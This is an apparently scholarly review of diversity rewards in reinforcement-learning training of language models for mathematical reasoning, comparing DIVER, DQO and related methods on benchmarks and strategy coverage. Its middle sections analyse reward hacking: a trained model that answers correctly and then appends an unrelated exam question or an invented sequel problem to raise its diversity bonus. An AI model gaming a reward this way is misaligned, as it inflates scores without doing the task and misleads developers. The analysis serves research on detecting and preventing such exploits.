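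Giving up the guarantee can be reasonable. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) allows non-zero potentials at the end of an episode to speed up learning, even though this may change the policy. A developer who wants varied solutions also wants some correct solutions to earn more than others. The case for the bonus then depends on whether d measures a worthwhile difference, which the theorem cannot establish.

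Another way to keep the original optimum is to reduce the extra reward to zero by the end of training, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes. Hu and colleagues also lower λ during training, but this barely weakens the bonus on solved problems because λ cancels there.

The diversity score also depends on the other rollouts, so the same response can earn different bonuses in different groups. This alone does not break the theorem. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a result that allows the potential to change over time, although that result still requires the potential to be zero at the end.

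The dependence affects what the bonus rewards, because a notation adds less equation diversity once other rollouts use it. Suppose four rollouts use the same method, and each writes its main formula in one of K notations, picked at random. The chance that a given rollout's notation is unique in the group is (1 − 1/K)³, which is 12.5 per cent for two notations and 73 per cent for ten. A model with only one method can therefore keep raising its equation diversity by learning more notations.

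### Benchmark gains

Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight rollouts per prompt. The most informative comparison is with Clip-higher, a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. DIVER uses the same clipping and adds the diversity bonus.

The equation version of DIVER averaged 43.0 per cent for single attempts across six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 42.3 for the wording version and 40.7 for Clip-higher. On three tests outside mathematics, the wording version did better, scoring 58.4 per cent, compared with 56.5 for the equation version and 55.2 for Clip-higher. But Pass@k Training, which rewards success within a set of attempts and does not measure diversity, reached 58.1. On four other models, DIVER improved the mathematics average by 1.3 to 1.7 points.

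The gains were somewhat larger with repeated attempts. In mathematics, average pass@8 was 60.8 per cent for DIVER and 57.4 for Clip-higher. With 32 attempts on the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, DIVER scored 48.9 per cent and Clip-higher 42.2, a difference of two problems. With 1,024 attempts on the 2024 AIME, DIVER solved 86.7 per cent, Clip-higher 76.7 and the base model 80.0. The model trained with DIVER therefore seems to have remained able to solve some problems that the model trained with Clip-higher no longer could, though it solved only two more than the base model.

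Some of the reported pass@k figures look unreliable. DIVER's largest gain over Clip-higher at 32 attempts is on the Minerva benchmark, where it scored 64.4 per cent against 54.9. But Clip-higher scored 59.3 per cent on Minerva with 16 attempts, and doubling the attempts should not lower the score. For the tests outside mathematics, the pass@k figures for the base model and Clip-higher are all identical, which suggests a copying error.

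### Evidence about strategy

Hu and colleagues also measured the diversity of each trained model's responses. The table includes Entropy-RL, a method that limits the loss of randomness during training. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings, so lower values mean more diversity.

| Method | pass@8 | Textual diversity | Equation diversity | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
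| DIVER | 60.8 | 0.702 | 0.477 | 0.881 |
| Clip-higher | 57.4 | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.841 |
| Entropy-RL | 58.0 | 0.549 | 0.294 | 0.954 |
| Pass@k Training | 56.3 | 0.441 | 0.200 | 0.967 |

The model trained with DIVER scored lower on both diversity measures than the clip-higher model, which used the same clipping but no diversity bonus. This may be because the measures cover all responses in a group, while DIVER rewards diversity only in correct ones. The clip-higher model produced more wrong answers, and its outputs became more random late in training, so much of its diversity may come from failed attempts. Comparing only the correct solutions would test this explanation.

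The cap on the bonus may also have contributed. DIVER's average textual diversity in this test was above the cap of 0.65. If scores were similar during training, many correct rollouts in the wording version would have received the maximum bonus, and further variation would not have increased it. Equation diversity was mostly lower, so the cap would have affected the equation version less.

Hu and colleagues argue that their two scores measure real differences in reasoning because, in the table, both rank the four methods in the same order as embedding similarity. But embedding similarity also depends on wording and level of detail, and the agreement is between averages for only four methods. It does not show that either score distinguishes a new strategy from a reworded version of an old one.

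Hu and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rank five models' responses to each problem. DIVER's response came first in 76.4 per cent of cases. They take this as evidence that the variation is not merely superficial, but the ranking criteria were completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. A model could do well on all of these while always using the same method.

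Hu and colleagues present two DIVER solutions to one problem as diverse reasoning paths. The problem asks for the smallest k for which there are at least 2,009 lists of k real numbers whose product equals the square of each number in the list. In both solutions, the model derives that the product must be 1, so every number is 1 or −1. It then counts the lists with an even number of −1s and gets 2ᵏ⁻¹, which gives k = 12. It justifies this count in one solution by noting that changing the sign of one number switches the number of −1s between even and odd, and in the other by adding binomial coefficients. The main strategy is the same, though someone interested in counting techniques might call the solutions different.

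A separate experiment gives better evidence that the scores are related to something useful. For each problem, Hu and colleagues sampled twice the usual number of responses and trained on either the more diverse half or the less diverse half. The model trained on the more diverse responses scored 1.8 points higher in mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other tests. The scores need not identify strategies accurately to produce this result, since they may pick out useful variety along with differences in phrasing. The responses also came from a model that was not rewarded for diversity, so the experiment does not test the scores as training rewards.

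Hu and colleagues did not count how many different approaches appeared in the correct solutions from DIVER and Clip-higher, so it is unclear whether DIVER broadened the model's strategies. Later work found that models trained for diversity produced more variation within the same approach.

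## Embedding rewards and irrelevant text after a correct answer

Embeddings are an obvious alternative to DIVER's scores, because they should respond less to changes in notation and phrasing. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses embeddings in a method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). When Chen and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems and checked only its final answers, it learned to answer correctly and then write about something else.

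### Diversity as volume

DQO samples k responses, usually four, to a prompt, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector of length 1. The cosine similarities between these vectors form a k × k matrix L. The diversity score is the determinant of L, which equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the vectors.

With two responses, the box is a parallelogram and the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The score is 0.0975 if c is 0.95, and 0.91 if c is 0.30. If the embeddings are identical, the parallelogram has no area and the score is 0.

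Chen and colleagues add α log det(L) to the quality rewards of the group, where α sets the weight of diversity. But the logarithm of a volume near zero is a very large negative number, which makes training unstable. They therefore add the identity matrix I to L before taking the determinant. They also give each response a bonus that depends on how much the determinant shrinks without it:

bonus for response i = α log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

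Here L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix of the other responses. Chen and colleagues prove that, for α = 1, the bonus lies between 0 and log(1 + k). The actual range is narrower, from log(1 + 1/k) when all the embeddings are identical to log 2 when the embedding of response i is at right angles to all the others. For four responses, the bonus ranges from 0.22 to 0.69.

### Average distance and clusters

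Averaging the distances between responses would be simpler, but the average can be high when the responses form a few clusters that lie far apart. For example, a model making four travel recommendations could name two very different cities twice each, with a cosine of 0.2 between them, or four moderately different cities, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two. The average cosine distance is higher for the two repeated cities (0.53) than for the four different ones (0.50).

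| Four recommendations | Average distance | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| One city, four times | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Two very different cities, twice each | 0.53 | 8.8 |
| Four moderately different cities | 0.50 | 11.8 |

The average is slightly higher for the two repeated cities, because four of the six pairs are far apart, but the determinant is higher for the four cities, because a repeated city adds no new direction.

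Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city and give a reason, then sampling 100 recommendations from each. The model trained with GRPO on quality alone named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. The model trained with average pairwise distance as the diversity score named four cities, and New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100. The model trained with the determinant as the score named eleven cities, led by Budapest with 45.

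Seven of those eleven cities appeared only once, so the count makes the determinant's advantage look larger than it is. At these frequencies, two recommendations would name different cities about 6 per cent of the time for GRPO, 62 per cent for pairwise distance and 71 per cent for the determinant. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from adding a reward for embedding distance, and switching from pairwise distance to the determinant added less.

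Scoring diversity by the closest responses also prevents clustering. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) scores each response by its distance to the nearest other response in a group of six. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, scores each list by its most similar pair because averaging over all pairs reduces the effect of a single repetition.

All these rules affect how a method combines similarities, but not what the embedding represents. That matters little for the city task, where a traveller would want variety in the cities. But in mathematics, text on a new subject adds a new direction to the group's embeddings even if it has nothing to do with the solution.

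### A second question after the answer

GSM8K is a collection of arithmetic word problems. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to write its final answer after four hash signs. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the model must find her total. The trained model correctly works out that she has 40 silver coins and 110 coins in total. It then writes a multiple-choice question about the last digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵ and begins to solve it.

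For two responses with cosine similarity c, the matrix L + I has 2s on the diagonal and c elsewhere, so its determinant is 4 − c². Leaving out one response leaves a single entry, 2. With α = 1, the bonus is therefore log[(4 − c²)/2]. If text added after a correct answer lowers c from 0.95 to 0.30, the bonus rises from about 0.44 to 0.67 without reducing the reward for correctness.

GRPO would cancel this bonus in a group of two responses, as it does any pairwise distance, but the incentive remains in a group of four. If all four responses have a cosine of 0.95 with one another, each earns a bonus of 0.27. If one of them adds unrelated text and its cosine with the others falls to 0.30, its bonus rises to 0.66, while the others each get 0.32. If all four are correct and GRPO normalises the bonus as usual, the response with the extra text gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the solution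 with the rearranged equation got under DIVER's scores.

The range of the bonus also explains why the model still answers the question. If a correct answer is worth 1 and α is 1, greater diversity can add at most 0.47 in a group of four, which is less than the model loses by answering wrongly. A correct answer followed by unrelated text earns both rewards.

DQO has no correctness gate, but one like DIVER's would still have rewarded the coin response. The gate checks only the final answer, which was right, while the embedding is computed from the whole text. Multiplying the rewards would not help either. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) divides each response's reward by one plus its summed similarity to the others, so a response with no reward for correctness gains nothing from being different. But if a correct response in the group of four has a reward of 1, lowering its similarity to each of the others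 from 0.95 to 0.30 would raise the divided reward from 0.26 to 0.53.

Chen and colleagues' geometric account of DQO describes the same problem. When α equals the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy samples groups of responses in proportion to the squared volume of a box. Each edge of the box points in the direction of one response's embedding, and a higher quality reward makes the edge longer. If the quality reward depends only on the final answer, every correct response gets the same increase in length, and adding unrelated text changes the edge's direction without lowering that reward. Edges are also shorter for responses that are less likely under the reference model, but this may be weak protection because an exam question is a fairly likely continuation for a model trained on mathematical text.

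It is also unclear how much of this behavior the diversity reward caused. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, may sometimes have continued into another exam question before this training, so the reward may have strengthened the behavior instead of creating it. Chen and colleagues print a single example of the exploit and do not report how often it occurred, either in this model or in one trained on correct answers alone. In either case, the extra question contributes nothing to Gretchen's problem and raises the diversity score.

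GSM8K may also encourage this behaviour because few of its problems can be solved in substantially different ways. When Lee and colleagues filtered for problems with several workable approaches, only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K problems passed, compared with about a third of the MATH training problems. The GSM8K count is probably too low, since the filter also removed problems whose solutions averaged fewer than 300 tokens. Still, simple arithmetic, such as subtracting 30 from 70 and adding the result to 70, leaves little room for different approaches.

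An embedding reward can also favour differences in how the solution itself is written. *DRA-GRPO* prints two correct solutions to a problem whose answer is 2419. One is concise and relies on formulas, while the other works through examples and checks for errors as if thinking aloud. The longer, more exploratory solution received a reward of 2.855, and the concise one received 2.782. Duan and Thomson object that the paper's examples differ mainly in style and voice and use the same underlying method. Nothing in such a solution is irrelevant enough to delete, so removing unrelated text would not prevent this.

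### Similarity to the prompt

Chen and colleagues first tried to fix the reward by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. Text on an unrelated subject should lower this similarity and therefore the bonus.

The model again adds related text. One problem asks how many hours Bobby spends on lunch and breaks over five days if he takes a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks each day. The model correctly answers 5. It then invents a problem about walking Bobby's dog, copies the prompt's instructions for formatting the answer, and solves the new problem.

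This repair can stop one kind of text and still reward another, as a numerical example shows. Suppose there are two responses, α = 1, and a plain solution has a similarity of 0.9 to the prompt.

| Text after the answer | Cosine with the other response | Similarity to the prompt | Bonus after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated exam question | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
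| New problem about the same person | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The unrelated exam question no longer raises the reward, but the new problem does, because it makes the response differ from the other solution while keeping the name, style and instructions of the prompt. Similarity to the prompt measures whether the text is on the same subject, not whether it helps answer the question, so an invented sequel can score highly.

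A stricter similarity requirement could lower the reward for legitimate methods. For example, a solution that turns a word problem into equations may be less similar to the prompt than one that retells the story.

### A reward model for the whole response

To fix this, Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score the quality of a response. In the geometric account, irrelevant text can then shorten the edge as well as change its direction. The researchers report that the exploit disappeared but give no counts to support this.

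With the reward model in place, DQO raised the share of GSM8K problems solved within ten attempts from 87.9 to 91.2 per cent. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 76.3 per cent, close to GRPO's 76.8 per cent. The share of distinct 4-grams among ten responses rose from 0.32 to 0.42. These figures do not measure how many different approaches the responses used, which Lee and colleagues later counted for models trained with DQO.

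The main drawback is losing the verifiable reward, since a reward model can give a high score to a wrong solution that looks convincing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits DQO in reasoning tasks, where developers commonly use an answer check. They report training times of 36.2 seconds per step for DQO and 36.8 for GRPO on reasoning, so computing embeddings and determinants adds little time. The comparison does not measure the effect of replacing the answer check, because the GRPO baseline also used the reward model.

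A reward model can also favour padding. *What to Edit Next* tested this by adding unnecessary modifiers to ten suggested edits. A reward model trained to predict clicks scored the longer version higher in all ten cases. Training the suggestion model on this reward alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters. The paper counters this with a length reward that allows more room when a suggestion has to name an object or region. The test was small, and the reward model had a different purpose from the one in DQO, but the result shows that evaluating the whole text does not guarantee a penalty for irrelevant words.

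*Forty Shades of Blue* rewards quality and gives the diversity reward only to responses whose reward-model score reaches a threshold set for the prompt. It also has separate penalties for length, language and format. A response with a second exam question would lose the diversity reward if the extra text lowered its score below the threshold. Otherwise, the response would still be rewarded for the difference, and the quality reward or length penalty would have to discourage the extra text.

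### Too much weight on diversity

Even with a reward model, DQO works only if the diversity term does not outweigh quality. Chen and colleagues varied the weight γ of the identity matrix, replacing L + I with L + γI. For two responses, this changes the bonus to

α log {[(1 + γ)² − c²] / (1 + γ)}

A smaller γ makes the bonus more sensitive to similarity. The second column below shows how much the bonus increases when c falls from 0.95 to 0.30, with α = 1. The remaining columns show Chen and colleagues' results on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, with the same α and four responses per prompt. Quality is the reward-model score, first for a single response and then for the best of ten.

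| Identity weight γ | Increase in bonus | Distinct 4-grams | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

At γ = 0.1, diversity rose sharply but quality collapsed. Chen and colleagues divide the quality rewards by an empirical maximum during training, so the best responses earn about 1. An increase of 1.29 in the bonus can therefore outweigh a large loss of quality. Halving α to 0.5 at the same γ raised single-response quality back up to 6.04, with 0.84 distinct 4-grams.

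Small differences in these scores may be unreliable. For the default setting, α = 1 and γ = 1, Chen and colleagues report a single-response quality of 5.92 in one table and 6.56 in another. This gap is larger than DQO's 0.27 advantage in the main comparison over PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on quality alone. The gap is too small to explain the fall to 3.44.

GSM8K was less sensitive. With α = 1, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.3 to 73.3 per cent but raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 91.2 to 93.9 per cent. With α = 2, single-attempt accuracy fell from 76.7 to 63.5 per cent, and the ten-attempt score no longer improved. A developer who looks only at the ten-attempt score could therefore miss much of the loss in single-attempt accuracy.

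### Removing text after the answer

A developer could compute the diversity score on only part of each response, instead of extending the quality score to all of it. The simplest rule is to cut each response after its first marked answer before computing the embedding. Neither the exam question after Gretchen's coins nor the problem about Bobby's dog could then earn a bonus. Developers could keep the verifiable reward and would not need a reward model.

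If the cut affects only the diversity score, the model can still write extra text without penalty. Stopping generation at the marked answer would prevent the extra text and save computation. Under either rule, a model could put the irrelevant material before the answer. For example, it could discuss the last digit of a sum of powers before counting the coins, and the embedding would again include the digression.

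Changing the answer check to use the last marked answer would give weaker protection. It would reject the response about Bobby, which ends with the marked answer 14, even though its original answer, 5, was correct. But the model could still pass this check by restating 5 at the end, or by adding text without marking another answer, as in the printed part of the coin example.

Scoring only the reasoning would also exclude text after the answer, if a program can reliably find where the reasoning ends. The scored text would still include any irrelevant text within the reasoning, along with paraphrase, changes of notation and the difference in manner that *DRA-GRPO* rewarded. For models that write a separate thinking trace before their reply, *Forty Shades of Blue* instead removes the trace before computing the embedding. Digressions in the trace then earn no reward, but in mathematics removing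 the trace could also discard the part where solutions differ most in strategy.

Chen and colleagues do not report trying any of these cuts, and no published study seems to have tested them against this exploit. The nearest experiment is by Hu and colleagues, who computed DIVER's diversity score on the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each response, or on all of it. Longer spans gave better results, which they take as evidence that the score captures more than surface variation. But a fixed-length cut, unlike a cut at the answer, can remove part of the solution, so the comparison does not show whether text after the answer contributed to the gain. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without a cut at the answer, then count irrelevant passages before and after the answer.

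## What happened to solution strategies in models trained for diversity

Lee and colleagues counted the approaches that models use after training with DQO or DIVER. They trained one copy of the same base model with GRPO on correctness alone, one with DQO and one with each version of DIVER. They then had their calibrated judge sort the correct solutions by approach.

### Approach coverage

A plain count of approaches would favour the more accurate model, because a rare approach has more chances to appear among more correct solutions. Lee and colleagues therefore use approach coverage, or cov@N, which is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions. They sample 64 solutions to a problem and keep the M correct ones, which the judge sorts into groups of n₁, n₂ and so on. A random subset of N solutions misses group i only if all N come from the other M − nᵢ solutions. Adding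 up each group's chance of appearing gives

cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a model is the average over problems, with N = 16.

Suppose all 64 solutions are correct, with 60 using one approach and 4 using another. Any 16 of them include the common approach, so it contributes 1. The chance that a random 16 include none of the other four is (48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61), or about 0.31, so the rare approach contributes 0.69 and cov@16 is 1.69. With 32 solutions for each approach, cov@16 would be almost exactly 2. Coverage therefore falls when a model uses its second approach less often, even if the model doesn't stop using that approach.

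The measure is also sensitive to small errors by the judge. A solution in a group of its own adds 16/64, or 0.25, to the measure. If the judge wrongly put one solution per problem in its own group for one model but not for another, that error alone would produce a difference as large as some of those below.

### Results after 100 steps

Lee and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on MATH for 100 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench and approach coverage on MATH problems.

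| Training | cov@16, 3B | cov@16, 7B | pass@1, 3B | pass@1, 7B | pass@32, 3B | pass@32, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | 1.956 | 15.19 | 19.10 | 60.30 | 66.52 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.761 | 27.81 | 37.08 | 64.44 | 71.70 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.508 | 26.48 | 31.86 | 63.85 | 66.20 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.524 | 28.22 | 38.36 | 65.93 | 72.19 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.573 | 29.31 | 39.42 | 66.67 | 71.11 |

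Compared with the base model, GRPO lowered coverage by 22 per cent in the 3B model and by 10 per cent in the 7B model. None of the diversity rewards prevented the loss. In the 3B model, coverage was slightly higher with DQO and the equation version of DIVER than with GRPO, but much lower with the wording version. In the 7B model, all three lowered coverage by 20 to 23 per cent, more than GRPO did.

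The choice of problems limits these figures. Lee and colleagues took 150 problems with several workable approaches and used only those on which every 3B model, including the base model, gave at least 16 correct solutions out of 64. This makes the estimates comparable but leaves out the hard problems where a second approach might help most. The problems also come from the MATH training set, and the paper does not say whether the researchers withheld them from training. If they didn't, the models may have narrowed more on these problems than on new ones.

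Some of the base model's variety may also be faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The researchers removed such solutions by hand before the human labelling, but for coverage they checked only final answers. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) checked for faulty reasoning when it compared GRPO with a method called VEPO, again using equal numbers of correct solutions. Blinded auditors found sound reasoning in 92.5 per cent of GRPO's correct solutions and 93.0 per cent of VEPO's. A similar audit of the base model would show how much of its coverage comes from valid strategies.

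### Seeds, longer training and a second judge

Two training runs with the same method can end differently because of random choices, such as which rollouts the model samples. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the 3B training with three random seeds. They also trained some models for 200 steps and had Claude Sonnet 5 sort the solutions from the original runs.

| Training (3B) | First run | Three seeds, mean ± s.d. | 200 steps | First run, Claude as judge |
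|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | – | – | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.450 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.587 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.453 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | – | 1.712 |

The trained models have lower coverage than the base model in every check. With three seeds, each method's average is more than four standard deviations lower. The drop is smaller under Claude, at 16 per cent for GRPO instead of 22, but every trained model is still below the base model.

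Averaged over three seeds, the differences from GRPO are all within the noise between seeds: DQO is 0.02 lower, the wording version of DIVER is 0.09 lower, and the equation version is 0.05 higher. The wording version was 0.27 below GRPO in the first run, partly because that GRPO run was high and that DIVER run was low. With Claude in place of GPT-5.2, the four trained models are within 0.08 of one another, and the equation version drops from first of the four to last.

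These rewards failed to keep coverage near the base model's level, but three seeds are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. For the equation version, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference from GRPO runs from −0.2 to +0.3, so the reward could have recovered up to half of the 0.6 that GRPO lost.

The 7B model has only one run per method. If seeds vary as much at 7B as they did at 3B, the gaps of 0.19 to 0.25 below GRPO are between one and two standard deviations. All three gaps depend on the same GRPO run, so one unusually high GRPO result could explain them. Showing that diversity rewards narrow a model's strategies more than ordinary training does would take more 7B runs.

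Longer training lowered coverage further. At 200 steps, GRPO and the wording version of DIVER had almost equal coverage, at 1.450 and 1.453. DQO kept somewhat more coverage, but its single-attempt accuracy did not improve over the extra 100 steps and was 25.87 per cent, compared with 31.39 per cent for GRPO.

### Where DIVER's textual diversity came from

During the same training, DIVER maintained the scores that it rewards, and between steps 25 and 100 they rose. Lee and colleagues split this rise in textual diversity (TD) into three parts. Let α be the share of solution pairs that use the same approach, S the average distance within those pairs, and D the average distance within pairs that use different approaches. Then

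TD = αS + (1 − α)D

and the change between two checkpoints is

ΔTD = ᾱ ΔS + (1 − ᾱ) ΔD + Δα (S̄ − D̄)

where a bar marks the average of the two checkpoints. The first term is the contribution of greater distance between solutions that share an approach, and the second is the contribution of greater distance between solutions with different approaches. The third comes from a change in the mix of pairs. If a model began to use more approaches, α would fall, and the third term would be positive as long as pairs with different approaches were farther apart on average.

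For example, suppose α rises from 0.70 to 0.80, S from 0.50 to 0.60 and D from 0.60 to 0.65. The three terms are then 0.0750, 0.0125 and −0.0075, so textual diversity rises from 0.53 to 0.61 even though a larger share of pairs use the same approach.

In DIVER's case, the first term accounted for 80.6 per cent of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach, so the score could rise without any new strategy. The figure does not show that DIVER varied the wording more within an approach than between approaches, because the formula weights each kind of pair by how common it is. For example, when 60 of 64 solutions share one approach and the other 4 share another, 88 per cent of the pairs are same-approach pairs. If the variety in wording rose by the same amount in every pair, those pairs would supply 88 per cent of the gain.

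The equation version gives more specific evidence. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that used the same approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. Equation diversity rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly stable in the mixed ones. The number of same-approach pairs cannot explain this contrast, because the composition of the sets was fixed. Part of the contrast could still be a ceiling effect if most equations in the mixed sets were already distinct. Lee and colleagues report neither version of the analysis for GRPO, so some of the added variation might have appeared without a diversity reward.

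### DQO's quality reward

How we judge DQO depends on which quality reward it received, because Chen and colleagues had replaced the answer check with a reward model to stop the irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues write the quality reward only as R(Y) and say that settings missing from their list come from each method's official implementation. This suggests that they used the reward model but does not confirm it.

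If the DQO run used an answer check as its quality reward, it tested DQO in a form that the method's designers warn against. The model could have earned the diversity bonus with a second exam question, which the judge would probably not have counted as a new approach. If the run used the reward model instead, the DQO and GRPO runs differed in both their quality and diversity rewards.

In the 7B model, DQO scored 5.2 points below GRPO on single attempts, and its pass@32 was no better than the base model's. This could be because the reward model sometimes scores a convincing wrong solution above a correct one, or because wrong solutions can also receive the diversity bonus. DIVER is designed to check answers, so its comparison with GRPO is cleaner.

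### Better scores with fewer approaches

DIVER was mostly more accurate than GRPO. In the first runs, both versions beat GRPO on single attempts at both model sizes. They also beat it on pass@32, except for the equation version at 7B, which was 0.6 points lower. With three seeds at 3B, the wording version averaged 66.5 per cent on pass@32, compared with 65.1 per cent for GRPO, while the equation version's gain shrank from 2.2 points in the first run to 0.1. At 200 steps, the wording version was ahead of GRPO by 1.0 point on single attempts and 2.5 points on pass@32.

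These gains can occur alongside lower coverage because pass@32 requires only one correct answer in 32 attempts. A model that always uses the same approach and succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts will solve the problem within 32 attempts about 97 per cent of the time. Variation within an approach can also help, since a different order of calculation may avoid an arithmetic slip. GRPO itself improved the 3B model's pass@32 by 4 points while the model's coverage fell by more than a fifth.

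Hu and colleagues treat gains in pass@k as evidence of wider exploration. In these runs, the wording version of DIVER had a higher pass@32 than GRPO but not broader coverage. A developer who cares only about solving more problems may still find DIVER worthwhile, but the gain is not evidence that the model learned more strategies.

### Narrowing under other training methods

Other researchers have also found that ordinary reinforcement learning narrows a model's solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts the different routes a model takes across 16 responses to each question. Across six benchmarks, the average fell from 3.24 routes in the base model to 2.66 after training, with the largest decreases in coding.

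The trained model also used routes that had not appeared in the base model's samples, in 12.7 per cent of its responses. On one coding question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search. The base model may already have known some of these routes, because a route it uses 5 per cent of the time has about a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Even so, a model can use fewer routes overall while using a better one more often, and Cov@16 would measure only the drop in the number of routes.

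*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (G. and Henderson, 2026) counts solutions without a language-model judge. It uses tasks with several correct answers, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which answer the model found. Training on correctness alone concentrated probability on fewer answers, even when accuracy held steady or improved. Judge error cannot explain this result, although different colourings of a graph may come from the same strategy.

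Their own method, Re:Max, trains the model equally often on each distinct solution, regardless of how many times the model found it. In their graph-colouring example with Qwen2.5-3B, it increased both accuracy and the diversity of correct solutions. In this task, a program can identify exactly which solutions are the same, so a reworded answer does not count as new.

Two papers on mathematical reasoning report methods that produce more varied strategies than GRPO. *F-GRPO* (2026) adds a weighting meant to keep the model from forgetting rare solutions. A GPT model scored groups of eight correct solutions for differences in derivation or mathematical approach, and F-GRPO scored higher than GRPO on all four benchmarks judged. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that its method produced 6.8 per cent more distinct strategies than GRPO on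 the 2024 AIME, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The F-GRPO comparison is stronger than the AIME comparison because every group contains the same number of correct solutions. The AIME comparison uses up to 32 correct solutions per problem, so a model that solves a problem more often has more chances to show a second strategy. Neither study compares the trained model's strategy count with the base model's, so the trained models may still have lost strategies, but fewer than under GRPO. Even so, both results give reason not to treat the results for DQO and DIVER as a limit on every training method.

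### What several approaches are worth

Losing approaches matters only if the model could have used them. Lee and colleagues' test with ready-made plans estimates how much several approaches can add. A majority vote over 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was right 58.1 per cent of the time when all followed one plan, 62.9 per cent with two plans and 64.9 per cent with four.

| 16 solutions per problem | Majority vote, one plan | Majority vote, four plans | pass@16, one plan | pass@16, four plans |
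|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.1 | 64.9 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.0 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

The average quality of a single solution is the same in every column because the researchers choose the plans at random. The gain may come largely from not using a bad plan for every attempt. Suppose a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time with one plan and 2 per cent of the time with another. If all 16 attempts follow one plan chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is about 64 per cent. If eight attempts follow each plan, the chance is 99.7 per cent.

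In the test, each one-plan set uses a randomly chosen plan, while reinforcement learning tends to favour an approach that the model carries out well. Narrowing to the better plan in the example would do almost no harm, so the table may overstate the harm from narrowing in models trained with GRPO or DIVER. The table also has no column for 16 ordinary samples without a plan.

The benefit was smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 67.4 per cent with one plan to 69.8 with four, a gain of 2.4 points instead of 6.4. When a scoring model picked the best of 16 solutions, the improvement from 74.6 to 75.8 per cent was not statistically significant. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity* (2025) reports that varying the prompts in mathematics gave a relative gain of 9.6 per cent, measured by whether any of 100 answers was right. It warns, however, that diversity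 may vanish under majority voting. A vote can discard a correct answer if it is reached only through an unusual approach.

### Approaches the model can carry out

Lee and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model to look for alternatives improves its accuracy. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote two sets of training examples for Qwen3-4B. Each example in the first set solved a problem using three different approaches, while each example in the second presented one approach in three formats. The researchers kept only problems whose solutions were all correct. When asked for one solution, the two trained models were almost equally accurate, at 69.0 and 68.3 per cent.

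When asked for three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, the model trained on different approaches got 67.6 per cent of its solutions right, and the model trained on different formats got 55.5 per cent. The gap was much smaller in the share of problems with at least one correct solution, at 69.8 and 65.8 per cent. Most of the advantage therefore came from getting more of the three solutions right rather than from solving more problems. On the AIME, the approach-trained model had the higher average but found at least one correct solution for slightly fewer problems.

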